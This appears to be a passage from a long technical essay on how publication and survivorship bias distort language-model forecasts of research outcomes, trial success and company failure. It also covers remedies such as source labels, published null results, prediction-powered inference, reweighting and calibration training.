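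But the predicted effects were systematically too large. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley says they were overestimated by a factor of about two.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still be too large, because correlation ignores scale. If four messages shift opinion by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is twice the true effect. Someone could use this model to choose the best message, but could easily go wrong in using it to decide whether that message is worth its cost.

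Publication bias can produce the same combination. In the example from Heesen and Bright, journals publish an estimate only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The table shows what a reader would see on average for four true effects, measured in standard errors.

| True effect | Average published estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 145% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 39% |
| 3 | 3.27 | 9% |
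| 4 | 4.05 | 1% |

Someone who believed the published averages would rank the four effects correctly, and their estimates would have a correlation of 0.98 with the true values, but they would overestimate some effects much more than others. If publication bias were the main reason for GPT-4's errors, the errors should be proportionally largest for small effects, whereas a constant factor of two would suggest another cause. An average factor of two is consistent with either pattern.

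There are other plausible causes. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three small models simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that tested 11 interventions in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers nearly as well as two standard regression methods, but their errors on the effects of the interventions were about twice as large. The errors were worst for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. The correlation between belief in climate change and action on it was only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 in one model's basic simulation. A prompt that spelled out a theory of how values lead to action raised the simulated correlation to 0.75. Simulated people thus acted on their beliefs more consistently than real ones, which could distort a predicted effect even if the model had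 never been trained on a selectively published paper.

Small variation among simulated people is a further problem. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments. The model's effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original study had found no significant effect. A biased literature could produce this pattern, but so could small variation among simulated people. If they vary half as much as real people, the same average effect will be twice as many standard errors from zero, so null results will become significant for a purely statistical reason.

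### Forecasts from newer models

The inflation is much smaller in recent work with stronger models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies and asked for the size of each effect, without simulating participants. The models had no web access, and Vivalt compared their forecasts with results that first became public in 2026, after each model's cutoff.

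The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its mean squared error was 0.021, in squared standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.040 for a forecaster who always predicts no effect. Across the same questions, when a model's forecast was one standard deviation higher, the reported effect was higher by an average of 0.86 standard deviations for Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. The differences between each model's forecasts for different questions were therefore about 11% to 16% too large, far less than a factor of two. Vivalt used both newer models and a different method, so the comparison does not show which of these explains the difference in results.

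The models' uncertainty was also informative. Vivalt asked them for intervals that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. The intervals from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and those from the older GPT-5.1 did so 65% of the time. The models gave wider intervals for effects that proved harder to predict. Their intervals were much better calibrated than those of the 2025 models that Epstein and colleagues tested, which were far too narrow, although those models were answering different kinds of questions.

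Vivalt could score these forecasts only against results that economists had released, so we can't tell from the test whether the forecasts allow for unpublished results. Tests on held-out text have the same weakness. If economists didn't release the trials with the smallest effects, forecasts that were right on average for the released trials would be too high on average for all the trials.

Selection can also happen within a paper. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions from the plans for 39 papers, but could match only 5,307 to a reported number. Many of the rest may have been badly specified, or the authors may have reported the outcome in another form. Some could concern outcomes that the authors measured but left out because they found no effect. Further checks reduced the main sample to 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

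Vivalt acknowledges that the sample is selected, and adds that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. The selection may be milder than in journals, because nearly all the studies were randomised experiments, which earlier research found less prone to selective reporting. Vivalt also dated each study by its first public release, often a working paper that no journal has yet accepted. A follow-up could use the same registries to contact the economists who have not released anything and ask what they found.

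Older tests of prediction have this limitation too. On BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark from University College London, 171 neuroscientists with an average of ten years' experience picked the right outcome 63.4% of the time and models 81.4%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes*. A model trained further on neuroscience reached 86%, as Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports. Someone who had learned which results get into neuroscience journals would do well on such a test even if they knew nothing about the results that don't.

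### A direct test with registered trials

Lee proposes a test that addresses the question more directly. A researcher would choose 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, and give models only what was known when each trial began, such as the drug, the disease and the design. The models would estimate each trial's probability of success, and the researcher would compare these estimates with the actual outcomes. Lee expects models to overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed, but the paper contains no results.

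Lee suggests looking at the probabilities that models give to trials that failed, but any forecaster who is not certain, even a perfectly calibrated one, will give some failed trials a substantial chance of success. Lee's main measure, the area under the ROC curve, shows only whether successful trials get higher probabilities than failed ones. Like a correlation, it doesn't detect whether all the probabilities are too high, so a model that gave every trial 30 points too much could still get a perfect score. The relevant comparison is between the average predicted probability and the share of trials that succeeded. If 40% succeeded and a model's average was 60%, it would be too optimistic by 20 points, however well it ranked the trials.

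Lee also suggests comparing medical fields, which would be a useful extension. For each field, a researcher could measure how much more often trials succeed in journals than in the registry, then check whether models are most optimistic where that difference is largest. General optimism about medicine would not produce this pattern.

Models may not lean towards success in every kind of task. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested models on a benchmark designed so that half of its biological hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the hypotheses too low a probability on average.

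### Correlations from a whole health survey

Another way to avoid publication bias is to compute every result oneself. In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues used a long-running American health survey of 80,000 adults to calculate 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and bodily traits. These include many pairs that no researcher would have written a paper about.

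They then drew 1,500 pairs for a model to judge. A third of the correlations remained significant under a strict correction for the number of tests, a third passed only a more lenient correction, and a third were not significant. The model, acting as an epidemiologist, predicted the direction, size and significance of each correlation and rated the strength of the evidence.

| Group of pairs | Agreement on direction | Kappa |
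|---|---|---|
| Rated by the model as high evidence | 73% | 0.49 |
| Significant under the strict correction | 65% | 0.25 |
| Significant only under the lenient correction | 43% | 0.09 |
| Borderline | 12% | about 0 |

Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. The model predicted size poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.21, and 41% of the references it gave could not be traced.

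The high figure rests on only the 23 of 1,500 pairs that the model rated as high evidence, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 54% to 87%. The 12% is harder to explain. If every correlation is either positive or negative, guessing should be right about half the time, and reversing answers that are right only 12% of the time would make them right 88% of the time. But a kappa of zero means that 12% is about what chance would produce. The most natural explanation is a third label, such as "no association", that appeared at very different rates in the model's answers and the survey data, but Patel and colleagues do not mention one.

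It is also unclear which pairs were borderline. The model rated 1,233 pairs "borderline" and another 244 "trending". If it was right about only 12% of the 1,233, it was right about at most 410 of all 1,500 pairs, even if it got every trending pair right. Yet it got the direction right for about 540 pairs in the two groups with significant correlations. The figures are consistent if the 12% refers to the 500 pairs without a significant correlation. In that case, it is a poor measure of the model's ability to recognise weak evidence. Patel and colleagues also call the model ChatGPT 4o in one place and a version of o1 in another, which are different systems.

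This study is a brief conference abstract, and its design is better than its reported results. Patel and colleagues asked the model to predict significance, direction and size, but reported results only for direction and size. The significance predictions would reveal an effect of publication bias, since a model that had absorbed this bias should predict significant correlations where there are none. A wrong direction could just mean that the model had no information about the pair.

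### What the null result gap measures

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that publication bias will do more damage once AI systems search the literature, propose hypotheses and review their own results with little supervision. This is plausible, because a system that reads only the successful studies of an idea may keep proposing it long after several laboratories have dropped it. Chauhan's attempt to quantify the problem is less convincing.

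The paper defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan calculates

0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56.

The 0.36 comes from a 2015 project in which about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated. The 0.92 is an assumed share of positive results in the literature, though it is close to the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project, published in *Nature*, that found similar success rates across several social sciences. Using a replication rate of one half would shrink the gap to about 0.42.

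The formula measures how often published claims are wrong. Both of its terms are about published hypotheses, so the gap between them would be the same whether psychologists had ten unpublished null results or ten million. In world B, where 90% of the published drug trials succeeded and every report is accurate, the gap is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, although fewer than one drug in five works. Publication bias causes some of the false claims, because journals that prefer significant results will publish more flukes, but a model would need to correct for false claims and unpublished results in different ways.

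Chauhan then multiplies three numbers, one for each stage at which a system might favour positive results:

- 1.4 for retrieving papers
- 1.3 for summarising them
- 1.2 for evaluating the output

The product is 2.18, which Chauhan calls an amplification index. Chauhan assumed the three numbers and did not measure them in any working system. The choices were made with other research in mind, such as evidence that summaries written by language models often overgeneralise. Lower settings give 1.52 or 1.33, but the index cannot be less than 1 because the definition requires each number to be at least 1. This rules out a stage that reduces the bias, for example by searching a trial registry for missing results.

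The paper also uses the index in two senses, sometimes as the product of the multipliers (2.18) and sometimes as that product times the gap (1.22 for psychology). The second figure cannot be a difference between two shares, because such a difference cannot exceed 1. Chauhan replies that the index is not a probability and that the number indicates a "saturated regime", but this doesn't make clear what 1.22 means. The paper could repair the definition by comparing the published success rate with the success rate of everything researchers tried, which would require a trial registry or a set of registered reports.

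### How failed companies disappear

Failed companies go missing from the record for different reasons than failed experiments do. A sponsor can withhold the results of a failed trial from the start, while a company that fails has often already produced years of news, accounts and advertising. Its share of the text shrinks after it fails, as journalists turn to companies that are still trading.

Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, explain how leaving out failed companies affects both the models and the tests that researchers give them. A model trained mostly on text about large, surviving companies learns what those companies are like. Test writers often start from news articles and look back, so they rarely ask about companies that went bankrupt or quietly left the stock exchange. Many financial datasets also include only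 companies listed today. Spectacular bankruptcies are an exception, since they get far more coverage than most successes.

Suppose 100 companies were listed ten years ago. Eighty are still listed, and their shares have gained 50% on average. The other twenty failed, and their shares lost 90%. An investor who bought all 100 in equal amounts would have gained

0.8 × 50% − 0.2 × 90% = 22%.

A researcher who tests a trading strategy on today's list starts from a 50% gain, so even a model that picks shares at random will look skilful. The error can go the other way, because companies also leave the exchange when a competitor buys them, often at a good price.

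Few researchers discuss the problem. Kong and colleagues found that two of 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025 (1.2%) mentioned survivorship bias. About 27% mentioned look-ahead bias, in which a test lets the model use information from after the forecast date.

Some evidence suggests that models favour large companies. Kong and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one in which models tended to prefer the shares of large companies when the evidence was mixed, and another in which they were more confident about larger companies. One would expect this from a model trained on data about surviving companies, but also from a model that is more confident about familiar names, as Ni and colleagues' experiments with films and songs suggest models are. Large companies also fail less often than small ones, so some of the preference may be justified. To separate these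 explanations, a researcher could ask a model for the probability that each company fails within five years and compare its answers with the real failure rates for companies of the same size.

Adding the failed companies back to a test fixes only part of the problem. A researcher can measure how much survivorship inflated a strategy's returns by running the strategy on today's list of companies and on the full list from ten years ago. This comparison doesn't show whether the model was too optimistic about the companies that failed. Start-ups have no stock exchange listing, but a government register of new companies could provide the full list. Databases compiled from press coverage and funding announcements would miss many of the companies that closed before anyone wrote about them.

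### Forecasts from memory

A model can also do well in a test of past forecasts because its training data included the outcomes. The two problems are easy to confuse because both make results look too good.

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) give the example of a headline from 28 July 2020 about a government loan to Kodak, the photography company, to make drug ingredients. A model asked whether this was good for the share price might reason about government contracts. It might also have trained on the next day's article, which reported that the shares had risen by more than 300%.

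To test whether the model was reasoning or remembering, Gao and colleagues measured how familiar each headline was to it. They averaged the probabilities of the 20% of the headline's tokens that the model rated least likely. Text that a model was trained on tends to have fewer low-probability tokens, so a high average suggests that the model was trained on the headline and probably on the news that followed. If the model is reasoning, its forecasts should be about equally good for familiar and unfamiliar headlines.

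Forecasts by Meta's Llama 3.3 predicted returns better when the headline was more familiar to the model. A forecast one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher, and this difference grew by 0.077 points when the headline was one standard deviation more familiar. Familiar news might also be clearer, and so easier to interpret without any memory of the outcome. Gao and colleagues therefore ran the test with an older model, Llama 2, on headlines from September 2023 to December 2024, whose outcomes it could not have seen. In that test, familiarity made no significant difference.

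A model's memory can hide the effects of survivorship bias. A model that has read about a famous bankruptcy will easily predict it from the company's earlier accounts, so a test full of such cases would make the model look properly cautious. It could still be far too confident about obscure companies it has never seen fail. Lee's proposed test has the same problem, because a model may remember how a well-known trial ended.

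Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff, as Vivalt did, prevents it from recalling the outcomes. The training text still has a shortage of failed companies, which must remain for the test to measure survivorship bias. A researcher could ask a model today for the probability that each company on an exchange will fail, record the answers, and wait. The test would be sound only if the researcher kept track of the companies that disappeared.

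## What source labels and outside random samples can add

A researcher who tracks companies that disappear collects facts that the training text lacks. Developers can also add information during training by labelling each text with its source or by including results that would normally go unpublished. After training, analysts can adjust the model's answers by checking them against a random sample of cases.

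### Labelling each text with its source

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees a page's text but not its web address, so nothing outside the text distinguishes a sponsor's press release from a regulator's decision. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed a site name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict the document but not the site name. They left the site name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

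Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens, with web addresses added to the documents, and it averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. The same model trained without addresses scored 55.7%, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Replacing each address with a random string again gave 56.7%, so the benefit came from showing which documents belonged together, not from the names. The model also learned what each group was like. It scored 60.9% on a set of common-sense questions when the prompt began with factmonster.com, the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

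*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that URLs sped up training but that quality scores and topic labels did not. *Beyond URLs* (2025) suggests this is because only fine-grained labels help. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones, because models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words. This may limit the benefit for questions about a drug, most of which are short. Some developers use labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training text.

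Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested whether labels help a model keep conflicting facts apart. They trained models on news articles with or without labels giving the address, country and continent, then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes census figures. A model passed if its preference moved to the right answer for each of two countries. Every prompt in this comparison named the country. Labels in training raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for 1-billion-parameter models and from 21.4% to 24.1% for 3-billion-parameter models. These gains are small, and each comes from a single training run.

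In a more direct test of missing data, Mukherjee and colleagues left all of one continent's news out of the training text. The models then predicted that continent's articles less well, with or without source labels.

The earlier notation for the bias factor shows why. Labels change what a model learns from p(*y* | *x*, *R* = 1) to p(*y* | *x*, source, *R* = 1), which still covers only recorded cases. Suppose that in world B, where 18% of trials succeed, the corpus contains the 100 journal reports and a registry's results for another 100 randomly drawn trials. Successes make up 90 of the journal reports and 18 of the registry results. Without labels, the model would learn the combined success rate of 108 out of 200, or 54%. With labels, it can learn 90% for the journals and 18% for the registry.

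That is a large improvement, but the frequencies alone do not determine which rate the model should use for a question about all trials. The model would also need information that the registry's trials were a random draw. If the corpus had only two journals, with success rates of 95% and 85%, a model could distinguish them perfectly, but any weighted average of the two rates would still be at least 85%.

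### Learning which sources to trust

A model might learn from its training which source labels mark reliable text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about the aliases and on statements of who each alias was. Each statement began with one of two otherwise meaningless tags, chosen according to whether the statement agreed with the answers.

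The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, without any questions. The model's answers followed these statements more often when they carried the tag that had been reliable. The effect was small but held up over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models. However, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on statements with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result.

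*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with two invented news outlets that disagreed about chatbots. Other training examples matched one outlet more often than the other, and the fine-tuned model learned to give that outlet's answers.

In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. This works when the rest of the text is right. A registry full of failed trials would often contradict optimistic articles about the same drugs, so learning reliability this way could lower a model's trust in the registry, even though it is the better source.

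Developers could instead describe a source's weakness in the label, for example with a note that a journal rarely prints failures. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this would work. It fine-tuned models on false documents, some of which began with a notice that the content was false. The notices made the models less likely to treat outrageous claims as true but had little or no effect on plausible ones. The models could easily identify the notices when asked, so they had the relevant information but did not use it during training. Claims that a new drug works are usually plausible, so a note about the journal might not change how a model treats them.

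### Adding the failures

If labels can't replace missing results, the obvious remedy is to publish those results. Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to make economic sense, because finding a record of someone else's failed attempt took more effort than trying again. Language models can search far more text than a person can, which makes such records worth keeping. Lee cites a 2014 study by Franco and colleagues, which found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

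Some evidence suggests that models can learn from failures. Lee reports that a language model predicted the outcomes of chemical reactions more accurately after Toniato and colleagues (2025) added failed reactions to its training, but does not say by how much. In another study Lee cites, a generative model trained only on failed attempts became many times more likely to succeed at tasks where success is rare. Both studies concern a different benefit from the one at issue here. A failed reaction shows a chemist which ingredients do not combine even if nobody knows what share of all failures the collection includes, but a model's estimate of how often reactions fail depends on that share.

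The table holds World B's 90 published successes fixed and varies the share of its 820 failures that sponsors publish, to show how much that share matters.

| Share of failures published | Published failures | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 82 | 52% |
| 25% | 205 | 31% |
| 50% | 410 | 18% |

The first few published failures reduce the error most. Publishing 72 more failures removes over half of the error, but the error disappears only when sponsors publish failures as often as successes. With a voluntary archive, sponsors would probably publish failures much less often than that, and they would choose which ones to include.

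Lee also worries about the quality of null results, since one from a large, careful trial shows that a drug does not work, but one from a badly run trial shows very little. Lee proposes sorting failures into methodological errors, sound null results and unclear cases, and testing whether the sorting matters. Models would be given Lee's test on registered trials with prompts that add nothing, related successes, related failures, both, or both with the causes of failure identified. Lee expects models given only successes to do worse than models given nothing. Nobody has yet reported running this test, which would need fairly few resources because only the prompt changes.

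### Correcting a model with a small random sample

A method called prediction-powered inference uses a model's predictions without assuming that they are unbiased. Suppose a register lists 10,000 completed trials, and someone wants to know what share succeeded. For each trial, a model predicts the chance of success, *f*, from the registered plan. The average prediction is 70%. An auditor then picks 100 of the trials at random and finds out what really happened. Twenty succeeded, but the model's average prediction for those 100 trials was 72%, so it was 52 points too high. Subtracting this error from the average for the whole register gives

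70% − 52% = 18%.

In general, if *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the estimate is

average of *f* over the *N* listed trials + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the *n* audited trials.

The first term has an expected value equal to the mean of *f*, and the second has an expected value equal to the mean of *Y* minus the mean of *f*. When the terms are added, the two means of *f* cancel, leaving the true success rate however biased the model is. If publication bias has made the model far too optimistic, the second term subtracts the excess measured in the audit.

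The audit alone would have given 20%, which is also an unbiased estimate. The model's contribution is precision. Its predictions indicate that the auditor happened to draw slightly more promising trials than average, so the estimate moves down by two points. The variance of the combined estimate is approximately

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

With a long register the first term is tiny, so the model's effect on precision depends on how much its errors vary from trial to trial. An error that is the same for every trial has no effect. If the model explains a fraction *R*² of the variation in outcomes, and its only systematic error is a constant, auditing *n* trials gives the same precision as auditing *n*/(1 − *R*²) trials without the model. With an *R*² of 0.2, 100 audited trials give the precision of 125, and the standard error falls from 3.8 to 3.4 percentage points. If the model's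 errors vary more than the outcomes do, using it makes the estimate less precise.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on social attitudes and one on health. A much larger census survey had the same background information, such as age and education, but not the answers. Models trained on survey data predicted the answers from this information, which increased the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%. Language models simulating respondents produced a smaller gain.

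Those figures correspond to an *R*² of only about 0.07 to 0.11, because people's answers are hard to predict from a few background facts. Still, a 10% gain on a survey of 1,000 people is equivalent to about 100 more interviews. Wei and Zhu found larger gains for health than for opinions, and smaller gains for estimating how an answer varied with background than for estimating its average.

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) reports that language models' predictions are useful for some survey questions and nearly useless for others, and that it is hard to tell which before people have answered. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that adding simulated answers works better than using human answers alone when researchers have background information on many people and the predictions are reasonably accurate.

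Wei and Zhu stress that the method improves precision but does not make a sample representative. If half of the sponsors with failed trials refuse to talk to the auditor and all the others cooperate, the audit will contain too many successes and the estimate will be close to 30% instead of 18%. The method also corrects only the average it was used to estimate. A user who asks about one drug still gets the model's original prediction, and a question about another population needs another audit. Each audit needs a register to sample from, and none exists for most of what people ask language models.

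### Weighting the cases that were recorded

Weighting is an option when a random audit is impossible. It makes the recorded cases resemble the target population in the characteristics an analyst can observe. Each recorded case with characteristics *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = share of *x* in the target population / share of *x* in the data.

Suppose large companies ran 80 of the 100 published trials and small ones ran 20, but the register shows that each group ran half of all trials. Each published trial by a large company then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each one by a small company gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If 76 of the large companies' published trials succeeded (95%) and 14 of the small companies' did (70%), the weighted success rate is 82.5%, compared with 90% unweighted.

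This is correct if only the mix of companies differs between the published trials and the register, which machine learning researchers call covariate shift. In world B, most of the error remains because sponsors of both kinds hide their failures. The right weights there depend on each trial's result. To make up for the withheld trials, each published success should count twice and each published failure 82 times, which gives the true totals of 180 successes and 820 failures. But an analyst could get the weight of 82 only from the sponsors' records. Even with the right weights, the ten published failures would make up 82% of the weighted total, so the estimate would be very sensitive to chance.

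Conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals to its past errors, has the same difficulty. Its guarantee depends on the new case being interchangeable with the cases whose answers are known, so that the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. With 99 known cases, there is then a 90% chance that the new error will be no larger than the 90th smallest old error. If the inputs have shifted, weighting each old error by *w*(*x*) before finding the cut-off restores the guarantee, provided the weights are right.

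For outcomes such as success and failure, the method produces a set of possible answers instead of an interval. Suppose a model gives every trial a 90% chance of success, and an analyst uses the 100 published reports to build sets that should contain the true result at least 85% of the time. For each report, the analyst calculates the error as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual result. The error is 0.1 for the 90 successes and 0.9 for the 10 failures. The cut-off is the 86th smallest error, which is 0.1, and each set includes only answers whose error would be no larger. Every set therefore contains only "success". These sets contain the true result for 90% of published trials, which meets the 85% target, but for only 18% of all trials in world B.

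Weighting by company size would not fix this, because trials with different outcomes need different weights even if they look identical beforehand. An analyst weighting a new trial doesn't know its outcome, which is what the analyst is trying to predict.

### Training a model to give calibrated probabilities

Another approach is to train a model on the quality of its stated probabilities. Igoe and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their benchmark of biological hypotheses, called EDB-Bio. Its questions come from three sources:

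- Tahoe-100M, a set of experiments on whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells
- DepMap, a project that disables genes to find out which ones cancer cells need in order to grow
- the GWAS Catalog, a collection of published links between genetic variants and traits

Each question states a hypothesis and gives up to 16 related results, some of them irrelevant. The model gives the probability that a particular experiment, whose result it has not seen, supports the hypothesis. Each source has 32,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions.

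Igoe and colleagues scored the answers in several ways. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the hypothesis was supported and 0 if it was not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than an unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5.

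| | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 30B before training | 0.297 | 0.270 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3 30B trained to state a probability | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3 30B trained as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.820 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which newer models have since surpassed, ranked the hypotheses well. But their probabilities were so far off, mostly too low, that always answering 50% would have scored better. Training made Qwen3, a much smaller open model, more accurate than either. In one version, the model wrote out a probability and received a higher reward for a lower Brier score. In another, Igoe and colleagues replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that produces a single number. Letting the model reason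 first helped before training but not after.

The trained model was also better at choosing experiments. Igoe and colleagues used it to calculate which hidden result would be most informative, and its first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average. Among models that simply named an experiment, the best reduced uncertainty by 0.062 bits.

Classifiers trained on two sources and tested on the third kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that came from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in telling supported from unsupported hypotheses. Their Brier scores on the third source were 0.254 when it was Tahoe, 0.234 when it was DepMap and 0.299 when it was GWAS. A constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25, so they beat it only on DepMap.

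### Whose frequencies the training teaches

By design, half of the hypotheses in each part of EDB-Bio are true. In the raw data, about 9% of Tahoe's measurements are significant, and the cells need the gene in 9.7% of DepMap's combinations of gene and cell line. A model that learns to centre its probabilities on 50% will look calibrated on any source balanced in the same way. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why calibration transfers.

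It may also partly explain why the untrained models scored poorly. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.332 on Tahoe and 0.307 on DepMap, where positive results are rare in reality, but only 0.079 on GWAS, whose catalog consists almost entirely of positive results. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a weaker form of this pattern. A scientist who knew that most drugs don't affect most genes would also have given low probabilities and scored badly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse.

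Anyone using the trained model on ordinary experiments would have to undo the balancing. If Igoe and colleagues had picked true and false hypotheses at random from all of DepMap, the correction would be simple. Balancing raises the odds of a true hypothesis from 0.097/0.903, or about 0.107, to 1. A stated probability of 80% means odds of 4, which become 4 × 0.107, or about 0.43, for an average DepMap combination, a probability of 30%. The actual correction is less certain because the benchmark leaves out genes that nearly all cells need and genes that are not active. Still, the selection is documented, so an analyst can estimate its effect, which is rarely possible with web text.

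Rebalancing can't fix the selection problem in the GWAS part. Its questions come from a catalog of associations that researchers published mostly because they were significant. A model can become well calibrated on these questions without learning anything about the associations that were tested but never reported.

A cheaper remedy worked almost as well for calibration. Igoe and colleagues adjusted each model's probabilities with a formula that has two numbers to fit,

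new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*,

using half of the questions from a source to fit the numbers and the other half to test them. Claude Opus 5's Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.200 and its calibration error fell to 0.031. GPT-5.6 Sol improved to 0.206 and 0.024. The untrained models' problem was therefore mainly one of scale, and a set of questions with known answers was enough to fix it. The fitted numbers are right for hypotheses selected like those questions. To get numbers that are right for the world, someone would have to fit them on a random sample of real hypotheses, which brings back the need for an audit.

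### Reporting a range of assumptions

Without an audit, a model could still show how its answer depends on what it assumes about selection. For example, it might estimate what share of the 1,000 drug trials succeeded from the 100 published reports. If sponsors are *k* times as likely to publish a success as a failure, the odds of success across all the trials are the odds in the published reports, 9, divided by *k*.

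| Assumption about sponsors | Estimated success rate | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regardless of the result (*k* = 1) | 90% | 84–96% |
| Favour successes by a factor of 5 | 64% | 51–82% |
| Favour successes by a factor of 10 | 47% | 35–70% |
| Favour successes by a factor of 30 | 23% | 15–44% |

The last column shows the ends of the usual 95% interval for the published rate, each divided by the same factor. The choice of *k* moves the estimate by 67 points, far more than sampling error does in any row.

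A useful answer would give the table, or a sentence based on it, and explain which rows are credible. The factor of about 30 from the comparison of psychology papers with registered reports offers some guidance, but drug trials might be different because some countries legally require sponsors to report results. A model trained on text about both could estimate that the factor for these sponsors is most likely between 5 and 30, which gives a success rate of roughly 23% to 64%, and note that it has no direct measurement. A reader who knows the sponsors better can choose another row without redoing the analysis.

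If a user needs a single number to make a decision, the model can assign a probability to each row and take the weighted average. If it considers the four rows equally likely, the answer is 56%. Anyone who objects to that figure can see that it depends on giving a quarter of the weight to the row where sponsors publish regardless of the result.

The table can also help researchers decide what to find out next. Suppose someone draws 20 of the 1,000 trials at random, gets all 20 results, and finds four successes. The 95% interval from those 20 trials alone is still wide, about 6% to 44%, but it excludes the estimates in the first three rows.
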